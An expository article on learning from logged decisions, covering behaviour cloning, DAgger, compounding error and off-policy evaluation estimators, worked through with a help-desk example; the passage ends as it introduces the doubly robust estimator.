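# Learning from logged human demonstrations and from logged consequences when feedback is noisy

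## What a log of decisions records

A decision log records past choices and, often, what came after them. Websites log the advertisements they display, hospitals the treatments they give, and support desks the replies their staff send. Machine-learning researchers use such logs in two different ways to build systems that make the same sort of decision. A system can learn to copy what people did. If the log also records some results, the system can instead learn which choices worked, and may end up choosing better than the people did. Developers train language models in both ways, on answers that people wrote and on signals of how well an answer served its reader.

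The vocabulary comes from statistics, online advertising and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning about acting to earn a reward), and the same thing often has several names. We can define the terms using a small help desk as an example.

### The terms

Suppose a customer writes to an agent with a problem. The *context*, x, is what the agent knew when choosing a reply, such as the customer's question. The *action*, a, is the reply the agent chose. The *outcome* is what happened next, in this case whether the problem went away. *Feedback* is the recorded report of the outcome, and it can be wrong, since a customer may tick "solved" out of politeness. Such errors matter later, but for now we assume the feedback is accurate. The *reward*, r, is the number a learner tries to maximize, usually computed from the feedback. Here it is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved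 one.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context, written π(a | x). "Always send the guide" is a policy, and so are the settled habits of a team of agents. The *logging policy* is the policy, human or machine, that chose the actions in the log. The *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. Finally, the *value* of a policy is the average outcome if that policy made all the decisions:

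V(π) = E[r(x, a)], with a drawn from π(· | x)

The E stands for an average over the contexts that normally arise, the policy's own random choices, and any remaining chance in the result. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain that the formula assumes each context arrives independently of earlier actions, and that the chance of a given reward for a given context and action stays fixed over time. They point out that the first assumption often fails in medicine, because a treatment can change a patient's condition for a long time. On the second, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) note in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that an estimate of value strictly describes what would have happened while the log was being kept. It also works as a forecast only if conditions stay the same.

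### The help desk in numbers

The agents have two replies to choose from, a short fix (A) and a step-by-step guide (B). They send A in 80% of cases and B in 20%, and they choose at random, whatever the question. A solves 50% of problems and B solves 70%. A log of 1,000 cases then looks like this:

| Reply | Propensity | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short fix | 0.8 | 800 | 400 | 50% |
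| B, step-by-step guide | 0.2 | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Both | | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

(A real log would not land on the true rates so neatly. With only 200 cases of B, the recorded share would typically miss by about three percentage points.)

A policy that copies the agents has a value of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. Always sending B has a value of 0.70. A policy that sends B with probability q has a value of 0.5 + 0.2q, so an even split between the two replies would solve 60% of problems. The agents never split the replies evenly or sent B to everyone, but the log is enough to estimate the value of both policies. This is possible because the agents sent each reply at least some of the time and chose at random, so the customers who received A were on average like the customers who received B. Many real logs have neither feature.

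The set-up is realistic enough. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns from logged choices. In one application, technical support, the context was the dialogue so far, the actions were pointers to possible solutions, and the reward went down whenever a customer asked for a human to step in. That reward does not quite measure the outcome people care about, because a customer who gives up in disgust makes no such request.

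### Three kinds of log

What a log is good for depends on which columns someone thought to keep.

| Columns | A sample row |
|---|---|
| Context, action | "Printer offline"; A |
| Context, action, feedback | "Printer offline"; A; unsolved |
| Context, action, feedback, propensity | "Printer offline"; A; unsolved; 0.8 |

Suppose the desk had kept only the questions and the replies. Each row would then be a *demonstration*, a recorded context and action to copy, with no outcome attached. From a thousand such rows, we can learn that the agents send A 80% of the time, but not whether they should. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrated action from the context. On this log, the resulting policy would reproduce the 80/20 split and therefore have the same value, 0.54.

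The feedback column shows B's lead over A. But a reader with only those three columns cannot be sure how the agents chose between A and B. If they had kept B for customers who sounded patient, the log might contain the same counts, and B's 70% would be due partly to the customers and partly to the guide. A column of propensities removes this doubt, provided that a random draw decided each choice and the propensities are its true probabilities. An analyst can also use them to reweight the rows to represent a different policy, a technique known as importance weighting.

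For this reason Agarwal and colleagues log every decision as (x, a, r, p), where p is the propensity. Dudík and colleagues call it "perfect logging" when the recorded probabilities are available. Otherwise analysts must estimate them from the log, and in complicated systems such as web search their estimates are rarely exact.

People seldom know their own propensities. An agent who sends reply A "most of the time" could not honestly log its probability as 0.8, but software can log the exact figure. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) uses a small language model as the logging policy, which picks one of K options. The policy gives 90% of the weight to the model's own probabilities and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the options. With ten options, each has a propensity of at least 1%, even if the model gives it almost no probability, and the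 log records the exact propensity of the chosen option. Yuan has in mind records that deployed systems already collect, such as whether a support ticket was reopened or a routing corrected.

The columns of a log are easy to record incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues report that editors at the news site MSN would sometimes lock a story in place, overriding the algorithm's choice. Typical systems then record only the override, so the logged action is no longer the one the algorithm picked. Delayed feedback can also cause problems. Clickbait gets clicks quickly, so a system that learns from whatever feedback has arrived will favour it for a while. The Decision Service avoids this by holding every row for the same length of time before learning from it.

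### Feedback on one action only

Most of machine learning was developed using labelled data. If a photograph is labelled "dog", then "cat" and "horse" are wrong, even though nobody tried them. *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* (2020) describes labels as a very strong form of feedback because the learner can work out the loss for actions it did not choose. A decision log has feedback only for the action taken. Researchers call this partial feedback, or bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't find out what the others would have paid.

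A complete record for the help desk would have 2,000 entries, with the results of both A and B for each of the 1,000 customers. The log holds half of them, 800 results for A and 200 for B. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe such data as biased and incomplete. It is biased because the actions the logging policy chooses more often are over-represented, and incomplete because there is no feedback on the actions not chosen in each case. Collecting more rows in the same way improves the averages but still leaves half of the entries blank.

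The short fix failed for 400 customers, but the log doesn't show whether the guide would have worked for any one of them. A failure would be as good as a label if exactly one of the two replies worked for every customer. But the short fix works for 50% of customers and the guide for 70%, so both must work for at least 20%. Even when there is exactly one right answer, a failure rules out only one option. If a ticket could go to any of fifty departments, one wrong routing leaves forty-nine. A success is much stronger evidence because it identifies the right department.

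Yuan measured how much accuracy is lost to the missing feedback on problems with one right answer, using Banking77, a collection of bank customers' queries sorted by what the customer wants. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 logged interactions, came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy the same model reached with full labels. The gap is small, but the conditions were favorable. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels, without errors for this comparison, and the training method used the wrong choices as well as the right ones.

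In theory, the harm from partial feedback depends on the number of actions. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) assumes that each context comes with a reward for every action, but that the learner sees only the reward for the action taken. It converts this problem into yes-or-no classification and tracks *regret*, which is how far a decision-maker falls short of the best one possible. With k actions, the regret of the resulting policy is at most k − 1 times the regret of the classifier inside it, and the paper proves that no conversion of this type can guarantee a smaller factor. With two replies to choose from, the factor is 1, so by this measure partial feedback adds no regret, but with a thousand products the factor is 999. *Learning from eXtreme Bandit Feedback* observes that partial feedback is also hardest to avoid when there are many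 actions.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the hidden list of rewards *potential outcomes*. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for crop trials in a 1923 Polish paper, published in English as Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Every plot of land has an unknown potential yield for every variety of crop, but a farmer can sow only one variety on it. Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, holding one ball per plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls vanish from all the others. From 1974 Donald Rubin extended the idea beyond randomised experiments to questions of cause and effect in general. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both responses on the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Imbens and Rubin (2015),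 in *Causality*, use a headache as their example. You take an aspirin and the headache goes, but you never find out whether it would have gone anyway. Statisticians instead compare averages across many units, which requires knowing or assuming something about why some units got one treatment and some the other. At the help desk, the choice between A and B was random, so the average effect of sending B instead of A is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

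The average success rates of two replies do not show whether they work for the same customers. Suppose that in one population either reply works for 50% of customers, only B works for 20%, and neither works for 30%. In another, either reply works for 20%, only A works for 30%, and only B works for 50%. A succeeds 50% of the time and B 70% in both populations, so both produce the same table of results. In the first, nobody could do better than to send B every time, but in the second, an agent who could tell the customers apart would solve every case. Unless something in the customers' questions separates the groups, no amount of logging will reveal which population the desk is serving. Neyman had the same problem with crops, because the correlation between two varieties' yields on the same plot cannot be estimated directly.

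### Two questions for one log

People use a log of decisions to learn either what the decision-makers would do in a given situation or what would happen if we did something else.

Predicting what these people would do requires only the association, in Holland's terms, between the recorded contexts and the recorded actions. Demonstrations are enough for this, even without knowing the agents' reasons or whether their replies worked. At the help desk, the prediction is that agents would choose A four times in five.

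The question of what would happen under a different choice is about cause and effect, and Agarwal and Kakade call it counterfactual. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* maps the terms onto those of causal inference. An action is a treatment, a reward is a response, and the context supplies the covariates, the background facts about each case. The average effect of a treatment is a special case of the value of a policy. The general task is to estimate the value of one policy from data logged under another, which machine-learning researchers call off-policy evaluation.

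Estimating a new policy's value from a log requires both feedback and *overlap*, which means the logging policy must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take. Suppose the desk is considering telephoning a random 10% of customers, which no agent has ever done, and sending B to the rest. Based on the log, the customers who get B contribute 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 to the policy's value. The calls could add anything from 0 to 0.10, so the total lies between 0.63 and 0.73, and we can't tell from the log whether the policy beats the 0.70 from sending B to everyone.

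## What copying recorded demonstrations achieves

Behaviour cloning uses only the contexts and actions in a log. People often find it easier to show what they want than to write a reward for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Language model developers clone human-written answers in the same way and call it supervised fine-tuning.

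### What the log loss estimates

The developer first chooses a class of policies, Π, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Training then looks for the policy in that class with the lowest *log loss* on the demonstrations:

π̂ = the π in Π that minimises Σ log(1 / π(a | x))

The sum runs over the rows of the log, and π̂ is the resulting clone. A row adds more to the sum the lower the probability the policy gives to the action the person took.

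At the help desk, a policy that sends the guide (B) with probability q has an average log loss of 0.8 log(1/(1 − q)) + 0.2 log(1/q) per row. This is lowest at q = 0.2, the rate at which the agents send it. In general, given enough rows and a policy class that contains the demonstrator's policy, log loss is lowest when the learned policy gives each action in each context the same probability as the demonstrator does. An accurate clone therefore copies mistakes too. If agents accidentally send the wrong reply in 2% of cases, the clone will also send it in 2% of cases.

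Outcomes appear nowhere in the formula, so the loss can't tell us whether the actions were any good. Here are three policies for the help desk (with natural logarithms):

| Share of customers sent B | Average log loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the clone) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 3.69 | 0.70 |

In this case, policies that predict the agents less accurately solve more problems. If A had been the better reply, the values would be in the opposite order, but the losses would be the same.

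Some analyses of cloning count wrong guesses of the agents' replies instead of using the log loss. On this log, the policy with the fewest wrong guesses always sends A. It agrees with the agents 80% of the time but solves only 50% of problems, fewer than the agents do. Minimizing the log loss at least preserves the agents' mix of replies.

### How one mistake leads to more

So far each customer has received one reply. Now suppose a conversation takes H replies, where H is the *horizon*, the number of decisions in a row. The context for each reply includes everything that came before, so the clone's early replies affect its later contexts.

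Suppose the agents always begin by asking which printer the customer has, so every later context in the log includes the printer model. Then the clone skips the question in one conversation, and the customer ends up following instructions for the wrong printer. No agent ever faced this situation, so the log has no example of how to recover from it. The clone's next reply is little better than a guess, and a bad guess takes the conversation even further from anything in the log. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

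Suppose that the clone has a 1% chance of a wrong reply at each step while the conversation still resembles the log, and that every reply after the first wrong one is also wrong. A conversation of 20 replies will then contain 2.0 wrong ones on average, and a conversation of 40 will contain 7.2, more than three times as many. If the clone could recover immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

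Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

Here J is the total cost over H steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and π* is the demonstrator's policy. The error rate ε is how often the clone makes mistakes in the contexts that the demonstrator reaches. The bound contains H² because there are H chances to make a mistake, and an early one can raise the cost of up to H steps. The bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with H².

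Their experiments show the same failure in video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a program learned to steer from the screen images. Training on more of the person's laps did not stop the kart falling off. The laps were all much alike, so the program learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A program trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, since it had no demonstrations of getting free.

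### DAgger: asking the demonstrator again

The solution that Ross and colleagues proposed is to collect demonstrations in the situations the clone gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's log.
2. Let the clone act, and record the contexts it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those contexts.
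4. Add the answers to the log, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the version that performs best on fresh tests. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. DAgger also helped with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where each guess depends partly on the previous one. A model trained with DAgger read 85.5% of characters correctly, compared with 83.6% for ordinary cloning. The smaller gain makes sense because a misread letter changes only a small part of the next input.

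How much DAgger helps in theory depends on how costly a single mistake is. The *recoverability parameter*, μ, is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In symbols:

μ = the largest value of Q(x, π*(x)) − Q(x, a)

Q(x, a) is the total reward from taking action a in context x and then letting the demonstrator make every later decision. The maximum is over all contexts, actions and steps. μ is about 1 if an agent can repair any bad reply with one extra message, but it could be as large as H if a bad reply might make the customer wipe the printer's memory.

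With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about μHε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best policy in the class over all the contexts collected. When μ is small, this bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². When μ is close to H, the guarantee is no better than the classical one.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding error. But DAgger requires a demonstrator who is available to answer questions, so a developer with only an old log can't use it.

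### Why the error need not grow with the horizon

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap between DAgger and cloning from a fixed log came from how people had analysed cloning. For over a decade, the H² bound had been a reason to think that cloning was inherently worse. The paper's main result assumes that the class contains the demonstrator's policy, that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same context, and that the total reward for a conversation is at most R, however long the conversation is. At the help desk, R would be 1 if all that matters is whether the problem is solved by the end.

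The argument is about whole conversations rather than single replies. Let p be the probability that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator at least once in a conversation. The two produce the same conversation until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever of them writes the replies. We can therefore estimate p from the demonstrator's log, even though the clone will later meet contexts that are not in it. A conversation with a disagreement loses at most R, so the clone's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most R × p on average. Minimising the log loss, summed over each conversation, keeps p small. With N policies in the class and n logged conversations, p is at most of the order of log N / n, which does not depend on H.

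The classical argument starts from the share of replies that are wrong. If 1% of replies are wrong and each conversation has 20 replies, the mistakes could all fall in 1% of conversations or be spread across 20% of them, one mistake each. A bound based on the per-reply error rate has to allow for the second, worse case, which introduces an extra factor of H (here 20).

The new bound is 8R log(2N/δ)/n, where δ is the chance that it fails. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate policies (N) and 1,000 logged conversations (n), and accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails (δ = 0.05). If R is 1, the clone's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the demonstrator's, however long the conversations are.

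The result also depends on *parameter sharing*, which means using one rule for every step. A language model does this, since the same network produces every token. If each step has its own separate rule, there is H times as much to learn. Foster and colleagues give these rates for the clone's shortfall, leaving out constants and minor factors:

| | Consistent demonstrator, shared rule | Consistent demonstrator, separate rule for each step | Demonstrator who randomises, shared rule |
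|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log N / n | HR log N / n | R √(log N / n) |
| Reward of up to 1 per step (R = H) | H log N / n | H² log N / n | H √(log N / n) |

In the middle column, N is the number of rules available at a single step. The old quadratic rate still applies where every step has its own rule and its own reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved that this rate is the best possible for problems with a finite list of contexts, even for a learner who can question the demonstrator, if nothing limits how much reward a mistake can lose.

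The last column gives the worst-case shortfall for a demonstrator who acts at random, as the help-desk agents do. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With the desk's 1,000 single-reply rows, the clone's estimate of how often agents send B would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. That error changes the clone's value by only about 0.0025, because the two replies' success rates differ by 0.20. In general, the less the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward, the closer the clone's shortfall comes to shrinking at the faster rate.

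#### Does asking the demonstrator still help?

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the shared-rule rate in general when each step has its own reward. Their example has only two contexts, two actions and two candidate policies, and a single mistake lowers the total reward by at most 1. In the worst case, every learner still falls short of the demonstrator by at least a constant times H/n, even if it can question the demonstrator at every step. DAgger's guarantee for a shared rule is μH log N / n, which is no better unless μ is well below 1.

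DAgger can still outperform cloning on particular problems. Suppose the agents open conversations in endlessly varied ways, but a bad opening is easy to correct in the second message. A clone trained on a fixed log has to learn the complicated openings, while DAgger can open badly and learn the simple correction. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example of this kind in which DAgger matches the demonstrator after a few conversations, while cloning can need arbitrarily many. They expect questioning the demonstrator to help in practice too, but for reasons specific to each problem.

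The comparison also depends on what is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole conversations, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count each context the demonstrator labels. Their version of DAgger asks about one randomly chosen context per conversation. If each answer costs C times as much as a row of an ordinary log, their guarantee beats the one for cloning when C is well below R/μ. So if a conversation's reward can reach 20 (R) and a mistake lowers it by at most 1 (μ), asking could be worthwhile even if an answer costs several times as much as a logged row. In simulated robot tasks with 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels.

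#### Experiments with longer horizons

To test their theory, Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks of different lengths. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right, and in the Atari game BeamRider, the player shoots enemies. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the demonstrator's average total the same. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider it was slightly smaller at longer horizons, possibly because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

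Foster and colleagues got a different result when a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The clone did worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, and measurements of the demonstrator's weights suggest that longer sequences did need a more complex network. The theory allows for this, because a more complex class makes log N larger. But anyone automating a long task faces the same drop in performance, whatever its cause.

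### When the clone cannot match the demonstrator

In all these experiments, the clone had the same network architecture as the demonstrator, so an exact copy was possible. People are not neural networks of a known design, so a clone trained on their demonstrations may be unable to represent what they do, a problem statisticians call *misspecification*.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested cloning under these conditions on simulated walking tasks. The demonstrator knew the exact state of the simulated body, while the clone had only recent observations. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, the clone's shortfall grew strongly, even with rescaled rewards, but it grew less with DAgger. Since Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks, Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification, rather than a shortage of data, may be the main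 reason that errors grow with the horizon.

There is now theory to support this. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the clone with the best policy available in the class. They use the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. Applied to whole sequences, their question is how small the factor C can be in this guarantee:

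distance(clone, demonstrator) ≤ C × distance(best policy in the class, demonstrator) + an error that shrinks with more data

For next-token prediction with the log loss, C grows in proportion to H. If the best policy in the class is at distance ε², the clone's distance can be about Hε², and more data will not reduce it. It can be worse if policies in the class can give almost no probability to something the demonstrator does, because there may then be no finite C.

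*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. A demonstrator produces sequences of 100 tokens, each "yes" or "no". In 99% of contexts, the demonstrator chooses each token by flipping a fair coin. In the other 1%, every token is "yes". The model has a single parameter that ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 in every context, which exactly matches the demonstrator in the common contexts. At 1, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.73 in the rare contexts, but it also rises to 0.525 in the common ones.

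Log loss is lowest with the dial at 1, although most people would leave it at 0. Turning the dial up reduces the loss on each rare sequence by 38, because the improvement adds up over 100 tokens. Averaged over all contexts, this reduction is 0.38, which outweighs the 0.12 that the biased coin adds. The lower loss has no practical benefit, since the model's chance of producing "yes" 100 times in a row is still only about 3 in 100 trillion. But the bias makes the common sequences less like the demonstrator's. A success rate measured on whole sequences could differ from the demonstrator's by about 20 percentage points with the dial at 1, compared with at most 1 point at 0. This is not compounding error in the earlier sense, because each token is independent of the ones before it.

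Rohatgi and colleagues show that a better training method can avoid the problem by keeping C constant, but it compares policies with one another on entire sequences, which is impractical to compute for large classes. They also prove that, when each step has its own rule, C must grow at least in proportion to H for any method that fits each step using only the steps up to that point. This rules out many variations on next-token prediction. However, the best policy in their proof is at a distance of only 2^−H, so the error is tiny even after multiplying by H. The dial example is more worrying because its error is large. For simple two-token models of that kind, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm whose factor grows no faster than √H. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can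 do better at every model size.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growing factor results from using Hellinger distance. They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the log loss minimises. The factor then stays constant as H grows, and the dependence on H moves into the part of the error that shrinks with more data. This is true, but a constant factor is less useful when the quantity it multiplies is large. In the dial example, every setting has a KL divergence of at least 0.31. By the usual conversion, that guarantees only that success rates are within about 40 percentage points of the demonstrator's, although one setting is within 1 point. For a developer who cares about success rates, Hellinger distance is the more informative measure here.

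A clone also can't exactly copy continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, so it will be slightly off at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even in a system where the effects of a small disturbance quickly die away, if the clone is a smooth policy with no randomness. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a growth factor of 2 to the power H, and shows that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces it. These are worst-case results. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but its clones did no worse over longer horizons. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of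 situations.

### Regret relative to the demonstrator

All of these bounds compare the clone with the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues call the difference regret, but they stress that the demonstrator can be any policy, good or bad. Beygelzimer and Langford measure regret against the best possible policy. A perfect clone of the help-desk agents has zero regret in Foster and colleagues' sense, even though always sending B would solve more problems.

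DAgger has the same limitation, because the agents' answers to new questions still show only what they would choose. A clone can beat its demonstrator by accident. If sampling error led the clone to send B to 22% of customers instead of 20%, it would solve 54.4% of problems, compared with the agents' 54%.

No method that uses only demonstrations can guarantee an improvement, because the learner doesn't know the reward and a guarantee has to hold for every possible reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, when each context includes the full history, the clone's largest possible regret over all rewards between 0 and 1 equals the total variation distance between its distribution of sequences and the demonstrator's. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event, so it is zero only for an exact copy. Any departure from the demonstrator's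 behavior therefore lowers the value under some reward. For example, sending B more often helps if B solves more problems and hurts if A does, and the agents' demonstrations could be identical in both cases.

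## Estimating the results of choices that were not made

We can use a log with feedback and propensities to estimate results that we can't estimate from demonstrations, such as how many problems the help desk would solve if agents sent every customer the step-by-step guide (B). The basic technique comes from survey sampling. If a pollster interviews everyone over sixty but only one in five younger people, each younger person's answer has to count five times for the average to represent the whole population. This weighting goes back at least to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. In a decision log, actions need extra weight if the logging policy took them less often than the new policy would.

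### Reweighting the log

Let μ be the logging policy and π the policy we want to evaluate. The *inverse-propensity* estimator multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and takes the average over the n rows:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] r

For "always send B", each row with B has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each row with the short fix (A) has a weight of 0. B solved 140 problems, so the estimate is 140 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.70. For an even split between the replies, the same log gives weights of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for rows with A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rows with B, so the estimate is (400 × 0.625 + 140 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.60.

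The estimator is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many logs collected in the same way equals the true value. To prove this, take one context x, and let r̄(x, a) be the average reward of action a in that context. Write w for the importance weight. Then:

E[w r | x] = Σ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r̄(x, a)

= Σ π(a | x) × r̄(x, a)

Both sums run over the possible actions. The second line is the value of π in context x, and averaging it over contexts gives V(π).

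The proof needs three assumptions. The propensities must be correct, or the two μ's will not cancel. If someone recorded B's propensity as 0.25 instead of 0.2, the weights would be 4 and the estimate would drop to 0.56. The logging policy must also sometimes take every action that π would take (overlap), because an action it never takes contributes nothing to the first line. Finally, there must be no hidden confounder. The proof uses the same r̄(x, a) for the customers who received a reply and for those who would receive it under π, and these averages can differ if the agents chose replies for reasons missing from the log.

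*A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (Kato, Abe and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that the new policy must not depend on the log used to evaluate it. Practitioners often break this condition. A policy picked for its high score on a log will tend to look better on that log than it is.

### When the agents never send B

Suppose the agents had sent A to all 1,000 customers and solved 500 problems. B might have solved every problem or none of them. The log would be the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the log must give the same estimate of B's success rate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

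The inverse-propensity formula returns 0 for this log because no row contains B. A statistical model could return a more plausible number, but it would come from the model's assumptions about B. Some assumptions are reasonable. For example, if we assume that B solves every problem that A solves, then always sending B would solve between 50% and 100% of problems.

Overlap can also fail for only some customers. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the two policies never agree on a fraction ε of contexts, an error on the order of ε is generally unavoidable. As with the untried telephone calls, the log then gives a range instead of a single value. If the agents never send B to the 5% of customers who ask about refunds, the range for "always send B" is five percentage points wide, which would be narrow enough for many decisions.

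### How precise the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth on any one log. For rewards of 0 or 1, the variance of the inverse-propensity estimate is:

(E[w² r] − V(π)²) / n

For "always send B", the variance is (0.2 × 25 × 0.7 − 0.49) / 1,000 = 0.00301, and the standard error, its square root, is about 0.055. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.81. All of it lies above the agents' current 54%, which is enough to conclude that B does better. If the desk instead sent B to 1,000 customers in a live trial, the standard error would be about 0.014 and the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.73. The log would need about 14,000 rows to match that precision.

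One reason for the difference is that only 200 of the logged customers received B. But about two thirds of the variance comes from chance variation in how many customers received it. If the agents had happened to send B 220 times instead of 200 and had solved 154 of those problems, the estimate would have risen to 154 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.77, even though B's success rate would still have been 70%.

The variance grows quickly as the propensities shrink. If the agents had sent B in only 1% of cases, each of those rows would have a weight of 100, and the standard error would be 0.26. Swaminathan and Joachims note that the variance has no upper limit as propensities approach zero. They recommend *clipping*, or capping the weights at a maximum, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. With a cap of 3, the standard error for "always send B" falls from 0.055 to 0.033, but the estimate falls from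 0.70 to 0.42. Clipping makes more sense when only a few rows have extreme weights.

### Self-normalising

A simple way to remove the noise from the number of B cases is to divide by the total weight instead of by the number of rows:

V̂(π) = Σ w r / Σ w

This is the *self-normalised* estimator. On the help-desk log, the total weight is 200 × 5 = 1,000, so the estimate is again 0.70, and it would still be 0.70 if the log had 220 cases of B with 154 solved. Its standard error is about 0.032, the same as for a plain average of 200 results. The estimate always stays between the lowest and highest rewards in the log, whereas the inverse-propensity estimate can exceed 1.

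Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) note in *Δ-OPE* that the self-normalised estimator is unbiased only in the limit of a large log. In the extreme case of a log with one row, the weight cancels and the estimate is that row's reward, whatever the new policy would have done.

A more serious problem arises without overlap. Suppose a new policy sends B to 20% of customers, as the agents do, but telephones the other 80% instead of sending them A. No agent has ever telephoned a customer. The inverse-propensity estimate is 0.14, as if every call failed. The self-normalised estimate is 140/200 = 0.70, as if calls worked as well as B. The agents' own policy scores 0.54, so by the self-normalised estimate, replacing A with an untested action appears to solve many more problems. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same failure in recommender systems. A learner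 that maximises the self-normalised estimate can raise it by moving probability away from the logged data, because this shrinks the denominator.

Two checks can help catch bad estimates. The first is the average weight, which should be close to 1 if the propensities are right and there is overlap. The second is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which indicates how many rows are contributing to the estimate. It is 200 for "always send B" and 640 for the even split. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends the effective sample size instead of the average weight, and follows the statistician Art Owen in rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1% of the log. But this rule would not catch the bad estimate for the telephone policy, where the effective sample size is also 200, or 20% of the log. The average weight there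 is only 0.2, so it makes sense to check both.

### Predicting the outcomes instead

The *direct method* does without importance weights. An analyst fits a model q(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context, and then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ Σ π(a | x) q(x, a)

The outer sum runs over the rows and the inner one over the actions. If the model uses the share of problems each reply solved, the estimate for "always send B" is 0.70, the same as with self-normalising. In practice, most customers' questions appear in the log only once, so the model has to generalise from similar questions, and it may do so badly.

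Suppose the desk uses a model from last year, before someone improved the guide, and it predicts that B solves 60% of problems. The direct estimate is then 0.60, and its standard error is zero because the estimate doesn't use the new feedback. An analyst who looked only at the standard error would be confident in the wrong answer. Refitting the model on the new log would help in this case, but not always. As Agarwal and Kakade explain, a linear model of rewards that are far from linear stays wrong however long the log is.

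Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out another weakness in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, which is that the analyst usually fits the model without reference to the new policy. The model may therefore be most accurate for the choices that matter least for evaluating that policy. If the log has four times as many rows for A as for B, a model of limited flexibility will mostly fit A.

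### Combining a model with propensities

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the logged rewards to correct them:

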